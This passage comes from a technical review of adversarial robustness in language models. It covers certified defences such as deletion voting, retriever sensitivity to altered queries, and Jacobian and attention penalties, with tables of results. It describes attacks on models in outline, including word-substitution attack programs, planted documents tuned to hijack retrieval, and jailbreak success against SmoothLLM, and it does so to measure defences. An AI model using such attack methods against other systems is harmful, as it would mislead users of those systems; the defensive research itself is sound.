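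The guarantee comes from the deletions. Suppose an attacker replaces two words and the deletion rate is 90%. Both words disappear from 0.9², or 81%, of the copies, which then look like copies of the original text. The classifier's votes can change only on the other 19%, so the leading class can lose at most 19 percentage points and the runner-up can gain at most 19. The predicted class therefore can't change if its lead is more than 38 points.

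In general, if p is the deletion rate and the two leading classes have vote shares s₁ and s₂, the certified number of edits is the largest whole number r for which

pʳ ≥ 1 − (s₁ − s₂)/2

With p = 0.9 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, the certificate covers up to five edits. Huang and colleagues prove that these edits can be insertions, deletions or replacements.

As with images, the guarantee does not depend on the network's norms, because edits can change the vote only through copies that contain an edited word, however sensitive the base classifier is. A less sensitive classifier might produce larger majorities and therefore larger certificates.

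The method counts edits in whole words and deletes words before the text reaches the tokenizer, so changing "bridge" to "brige" counts as one edit however many tokens RoBERTa splits "brige" into. A character edit amounts to at most two word edits, for example when a new space splits one word in two. A certificate for six word edits therefore covers any three character edits.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Ordinary RoBERTa | CERT-ED | Median certified word edits |
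|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam emails) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The method reduces accuracy far less than LipsLev does. The deletion rate limits how many edits can be certified. Even a unanimous vote certifies only three edits at a rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. The medians for spam and unreliable news are therefore the highest possible at the rate used. IMDB has a median of only 2 even though its reviews are about as long as the spam emails. Huang and colleagues point out that a film review's sentiment can depend on a single adjective or a "not".

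CERT-ED's AG-News result can be roughly compared with LipsLev's. CERT-ED certifies at least half of the items against two word edits, and therefore against any single character edit. Even if all its wrong predictions were among the certified items, about 43% of all items would be both correct and certified, compared with LipsLev's published 38.8%. However, the two methods were tested on different numbers of items, and CERT-ED's guarantees are probabilistic.

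CERT-ED also helped against actual attacks. DeepWordBug, which changes characters within important words, lowered ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on 1,000 AG-News items from 94.5% to 43.5%. With CERT-ED, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.9%. Most of these attacks presumably changed more words than the certificates cover.

CERT-ED needs more computation than LipsLev, which predicts and certifies in one pass. CERT-ED classifies 1,000 copies to make a prediction and another 4,000 to certify it. At a deletion rate of 90% the copies are short, but the 4,000 together still contain about 400 times as many words as the original text. CERT-ED estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the vote, not to RoBERTa's answer on the full text.

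Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran an earlier version of deletion voting on LipsLev's models. On AG-News, it lowered the accuracy of the Euclidean LipsLev model from 74.8% to 48.2% and certified only 4.6% at one character edit. On SST-2, it certified 22.4%, compared with LipsLev's 14.6%. They do not mention retraining the models on texts with deletions, which Huang and colleagues found to improve performance, so the comparison probably understates how well deletion voting can perform.

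### Larger and generative models

Most work on larger models still uses random voting. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses it because it works with any model, while methods that analyse the network's layers are hard to scale. *CluCERT* (2025) gives similar reasons, including limited access to the internals of commercial models, and focuses on changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends deletion voting with an adaptable deletion rate. The section on certified language models in Luo and colleagues' 2026 review describes only LipsLev.

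Generated text is harder to certify because it has no fixed set of labels to vote on. Acceptable answers can differ in wording, so a certificate has to concern some property of the answer, such as whether the model complied with a harmful request. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) provides such a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. The guarantee assumes a limit on how often an attack still succeeds after enough of its characters have changed.

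## Trained language models: do lower spectral norms go with steadier outputs?

A model can be steady in practice even if nobody can prove it. If lower spectral norms make language models steadier, edits to a text should do less harm to models whose weights have lower norms. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found no reliable evidence of this pattern, but they compared only seven models, which also differ in many other ways.

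### Search models and altered queries

A dense retriever turns a query and every document into vectors, then returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Most retrievers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. Retrievers don't generate text, so one changed token can't alter everything after it, but a ranking can still change abruptly when two documents are nearly tied.

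Li and colleagues tested eight retrievers. Contriever (110 million parameters) and BGE-M3 (561 million) are encoders, an older type of transformer that does not generate text. The other six have 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from generative language models. Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE are for general search, and ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed are for questions that require reasoning. The researchers changed the queries in five ways:

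- misspelling one keyword
- replacing one word with a synonym
- paraphrasing the query, either by translating it into another language and back or with a paraphrasing model
- swapping two words
- removing stopwords such as "the" and "does".

The effect of each change is the percentage by which it lowered a standard score for the ranking of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, a set of web queries that average six words, misspelling lowered the score by 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE, about 17% for BGE-M3, about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and about 42% for Contriever. Synonyms lowered every model's score by a similar amount, 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 13% to 20%, and removing stopwords by 3% to 10%. When words were swapped, the models differed most clearly on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, where Contriever lost only about 3% and several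 of the larger models lost more.

Paraphrasing lowered scores less for longer queries. On HotpotQA, where queries average almost 18 words, the loss was only about 3%. Some of the changes also make a query worse. One synonym replacement turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsteady.

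In a separate test, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker with full access to a model who plants documents optimized to match many queries at once. They added 50 such documents to collections of millions and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results. This happened for 89% to 99.5% of queries with Contriever, depending on the dataset, 0.3% to 11% with Qwen3, and none with GTE. Documents optimized against one model almost never worked on another.

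### The correlation with spectral norm

Li and colleagues estimated the spectral norms of each model's attention and feed-forward matrices by power iteration and averaged them over the layers. They left out Contriever because it scores documents by dot product, which favors long vectors and makes planting documents much easier. For the other seven models, they calculated the correlation between the mean spectral norm and the harm from each change. A positive correlation means that the change tended to do more harm to models with higher norms.

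The table gives the reported correlations for three of the tests. The p-value in brackets, from a standard two-sided test for seven models, is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated.

| Test | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.47 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.65) |
| Stopword removal | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.41 (0.36) | 0.31 (0.50) |
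| Planted documents | 0.01 (0.98) | 0.39 (0.39) | −0.04 (0.93) |

For synonyms, paraphrases and swapped words, the correlations were inconsistent or close to zero. None of the correlations with spectral norm was statistically significant.

With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about four times in five. The highest correlation in the table, 0.47, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.90. The seven models also aren't fully independent, since at least three come from the Qwen family.

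A very strong relation would probably have shown up, though. Li and colleagues also measured the average similarity between a model's document vectors. In the same seven models on MS MARCO, this similarity correlated at 0.91 with the harm from misspelling and at 0.97 with the harm from synonyms.

The mean spectral norm is also a poor proxy for the product of the norms. Ten layers, each with a norm of 2, have a product of 1,024, but if nine have a norm of 1 and the tenth has a norm of 11, the mean is still 2 and the product is 11.

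Rescaling weights can change the mean spectral norm without changing the model's outputs. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves every attention score the same, but if both matrices had a norm of 4, their average rises from 4 to 20.2. Doubling the learned scaling after a normalization layer and halving the next matrix also leaves the output unchanged, and normalization makes Qwen3's outputs insensitive to the scale of its query and key matrices. Li and colleagues suggest that normalization, residual connections and the discrete nature of text weaken the link between spectral norms and robustness.

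The models also differ in training data, size and attention direction, any of which could hide or mimic an effect of the norms. The Qwen3 family would allow a cleaner comparison. The loss from misspelling on Natural Questions fell from 17.4% in its 0.6-billion-parameter retriever to 10.1% in its 8-billion-parameter one, but Li and colleagues did not compare spectral norms within the family.

Another of their experiments shows that a correlation can fail to predict the effect of an intervention. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever with a penalty that pushes document vectors apart. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the average similarity between document vectors fell from 0.80 to 0.14 without any loss of search quality, but the model did not become consistently more robust to altered queries. Average similarity, their best predictor of fragility, therefore did not work as a training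 target, at least in this test. Conversely, capping spectral norms could help even though the norms predict little across existing models.

### Penalizing sensitivity at actual inputs

A penalty on the Jacobian acts on sensitivity more directly, because the Jacobian reflects the combined effect of attention, normalization and residual connections for a given input text. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) introduces a penalty based on this idea, called JacHess. It limits the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and therefore its spectral norm too.

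The full Jacobian of a language model is too large to compute at every training step, so JacHess estimates its norm with random vectors. The matrix from the opening section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), shows why this works. Its squared entries add up to 10. Multiplying it from the left by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), with a squared length of 18, and multiplying by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), with a squared length of 2. The average of these squared lengths is also 10. One backward pass through a neural network gives such a product without computing the whole Jacobian.

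A small Jacobian at one point does not guarantee a small one nearby. The function sin(1000x) is flat at each crest, but moving x by about 0.003 takes it from 1 to −1. JacHess therefore also penalizes the Hessian, which describes how quickly the slope changes. Computing the Hessian takes even more computation than the Jacobian, so the method samples a few output entries in each layer.

Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT, OPT and Llama 2, all released by 2023, on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They replaced up to 20% of the tokens with a marker for unknown words. The table shows the average score in percent on intact text and on text with 20% of tokens replaced. The L2 penalty discourages large weights, and the logit penalty applies only to the Jacobian of the logits.

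| Model | No penalty | L2 penalty | Logit Jacobian | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 → 67.1 | 75.8 → 67.7 | 75.3 → 68.0 | 78.3 → 72.9 |
| OPT, 125 million | 69.4 → 61.3 | 70.6 → 63.9 | 70.4 → 64.2 | 73.9 → 70.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 → 78.7 | 84.2 → 79.2 | 85.0 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 81.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 → 78.6 | 86.6 → 79.3 | 86.3 → 80.4 | 89.5 → 82.9 |

JacHess has the highest score in every row, before and after the replacement. Unlike the tight caps on the 145-million-parameter transformers, it improved ordinary performance, by 2 to 4.5 percentage points across the five models tested. Part of this gain may come from 1,000 additional unlabelled texts that other methods did not have. When JacHess used only the training texts, Llama 2 scored 87.6% on intact text.

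Much of JacHess's lead on damaged text was already present on intact text. It only slightly reduced Llama 2's drop in score from the damage, from 8.2 points without a penalty to 6.6. The larger OPT model dropped 5.7 points with or without JacHess. The small OPT model benefited most, with its drop shrinking from 8.1 points to 3.5.

The researchers also added random noise to the embeddings, and the JacHess version of Llama 2 kept its advantage as the noise grew. But random noise rarely points in the direction a model is most sensitive to, so this test reveals little about the worst case, which JacHess does not bound.

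The penalty worked best when it acted most strongly on the layers that were already smoothest. Concentrating it on the most sensitive layers reduced Llama 2's average score to 81.9%, compared with 86.8% without the penalty. Spectral caps may carry a similar risk, because they lower the norms of the matrices that stretch their inputs the most and leave the others unchanged. But the comparison is loose, since a matrix with a large norm does not necessarily make its layer sensitive.

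### Limiting how attention responds

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, apply a similar penalty to attention alone. Their Attention Sensitivity Tensor contains a separate limit for each pair of input and output entries:

|∂Z[i, f] / ∂X[j, g]| ≤ A[i, f, j, g]

Here Z[i, f] is entry f of the attention output at position i, and X[j, g] is entry g of the input at position j. The limit must hold throughout a stated region of inputs. In the example with the tokens 0, 10 and −10, where the output changed 67 times as fast as the input, the matching entry of A would have to be at least 67. ART includes the sum of all the entries of A in the training loss.

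Bouri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews and on QNLI, a dataset for classifying whether a sentence answers a question. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with three programs that could change up to 40% of the tokens. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, BERT-Attack uses another language model to suggest replacements, and TextBugger combines word swaps with typos. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly.

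| Dataset | Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDB | ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI | ART | 90.7 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

These are by far the largest gains of the three methods, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the paper's figures conflict. The main result for IMDB without an attack is 91.9%, while eight of the nine penalty strengths in a separate comparison gave 99.6% or more. Changing the penalty strength is unlikely to explain this difference.

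The training time is also hard to explain. With texts of 256 tokens, the tensor for one BERT attention head has more than 3 billion entries, and the published algorithm goes through them one by one. Yet one pass through the IMDB training set took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary fine-tuning. The program presumably uses a shortcut or an approximation.

Bouri and colleagues also claim that 93.8% of their IMDB predictions are certified against embedding shifts of length up to 1, but their proof does not establish this. It bounds only the change in the winning logit, and the runner-up logit can rise at the same time. The formula also measures the sensitivity of the rest of the network by its slope at one point, and the slope may be steeper nearby.

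According to a related proposition, the largest entry of A is a Lipschitz constant for attention when changes are measured by their largest entry. The argument fails for a function that adds two numbers. Both of its rates of change are 1, but raising each number by 1 raises the sum by 2. The correct bound is the largest sum of A's entries for any single output.

The image experiments in the same paper compare ART with SpecFormer's penalty on the spectral norms of the weights. On CIFAR-10, under a two-step attack, a small vision transformer classified 22.4% of images correctly with ordinary training, 29.5% with SpecFormer's penalty and 48.3% with ART. On a second architecture, the figures were 20.3%, 20.5% and 49.6%. A two-step attack is weak, so the real difference in robustness could be smaller. In most of the JaSMin tests, penalising attention's response also worked better than penalising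 the weights.

### Correcting the average shift

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, consider random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout, rather than deliberate attacks. Such changes can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction. For example, ReLU turns 0 into 0, but if the input moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average output rises from 0 to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues estimate such shifts in the logits and subtract them.

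They argue that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness when the average shift is large. Their limit on how much an output can change is

C + c · γ · √(2n · ln(2m/φ))

where C is the largest average shift, c the largest change to any input entry, γ the Lipschitz constant, n the number of entries, m the number of inputs and φ the permitted probability of failure. Lowering γ reduces the second term, and they treat C as a separate obstacle.

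But C also depends on γ. If distances are Euclidean, changing n entries by at most c moves the input by at most c√n, so the output moves by at most γc√n. The average shift has the same limit. With m = 70 and φ = 0.05, values used in the experiments, the second term alone is about 4γc√n. So the Lipschitz bound alone is tighter than the whole formula, and it always holds. A model with a small Lipschitz constant can still be fragile, but only because its margins may also be small.

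The correction is nevertheless useful because ordinary language models have no small Lipschitz bound. The simplest version subtracts a constant from each logit. On one yes-or-no task, changing the prompt's format lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 20.9 percentage points. Subtracting the constant recovered 11.1 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 10.1 points. The model became more accurate on altered prompts without becoming steadier, because the constant moved the point at which the model switches answers, while the logits still changed exactly as much with each change in the prompt.

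A more flexible version uses a linear formula to predict the shift from the model's internal features. Fitting the formula requires original and altered prompts but no correct answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this version on nine classification tasks, using only task-model combinations where the alterations clearly reduced accuracy. Format changes affect the prompt's template, and text changes include typos, markup and invisible or lookalike characters. The table's figures are averages over tasks.

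| Model | Altered part | Accuracy lost to the alteration | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

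The method recovers much of the lost accuracy in most rows, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered prompts. Results also vary greatly between tasks. For Llama with altered formats, the share of lost accuracy recovered has a standard deviation of 97 percentage points.

The correction also raised the share of prompts for which Zhou and colleagues could give a statistical guarantee. For Qwen with altered formats, the share rose from 9.4% to 55.7%. The guarantee covers random changes of the kind tested and allows a failure rate of up to 10%, so it is much weaker than a certificate against every possible edit.

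Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on generated answers, which hardly any of the other experiments here cover. Text changes lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34.3 percentage points. Correcting the features in layer 8 recovered about 69% of this loss, but correcting those in layer 32 made it about 80% worse. They describe these results as preliminary.

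### Models that differ only in their weight constraints

None of the main experiments in these four papers measures how much outputs change with the prompt in language models that differ only in whether they have a spectral constraint. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Newhouse and colleagues attacked come closer to this design, but they are image models and were trained with different optimizers.

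For language models, the nearest substitute for a spectral-norm constraint is the L2 penalty in the experiments by Jukić and Šnajder. It adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which equals the sum of all the squared singular values. With 20% of the tokens replaced, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.2 points to 7.3 for Llama 2, from 5.7 to 5.0 for the larger OPT model, and from 8.1 to 6.7 for the smaller one. BERT's accuracy dropped by 8.1 points with or without the penalty.

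The improvements are small, and an L2 penalty does not single out the largest singular value. In the two larger models, fine-tuning left the original weight matrices unchanged and trained only small additions to them, so the penalty could hardly change the norms of the full matrices. Jukić and Šnajder do not report how far the spectral norms fell in any of the models.

A direct test would be to train several copies of one model from the same starting weights, with the same data and optimizer but different spectral-norm caps, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change after edits that preserve the meaning. Since a cap can shrink all the logits, which makes the probabilities look steadier, the test should first adjust each model's temperature to minimize validation loss. It should also include edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "now" to "not", because otherwise a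 model that ignored every edit would get the best result.
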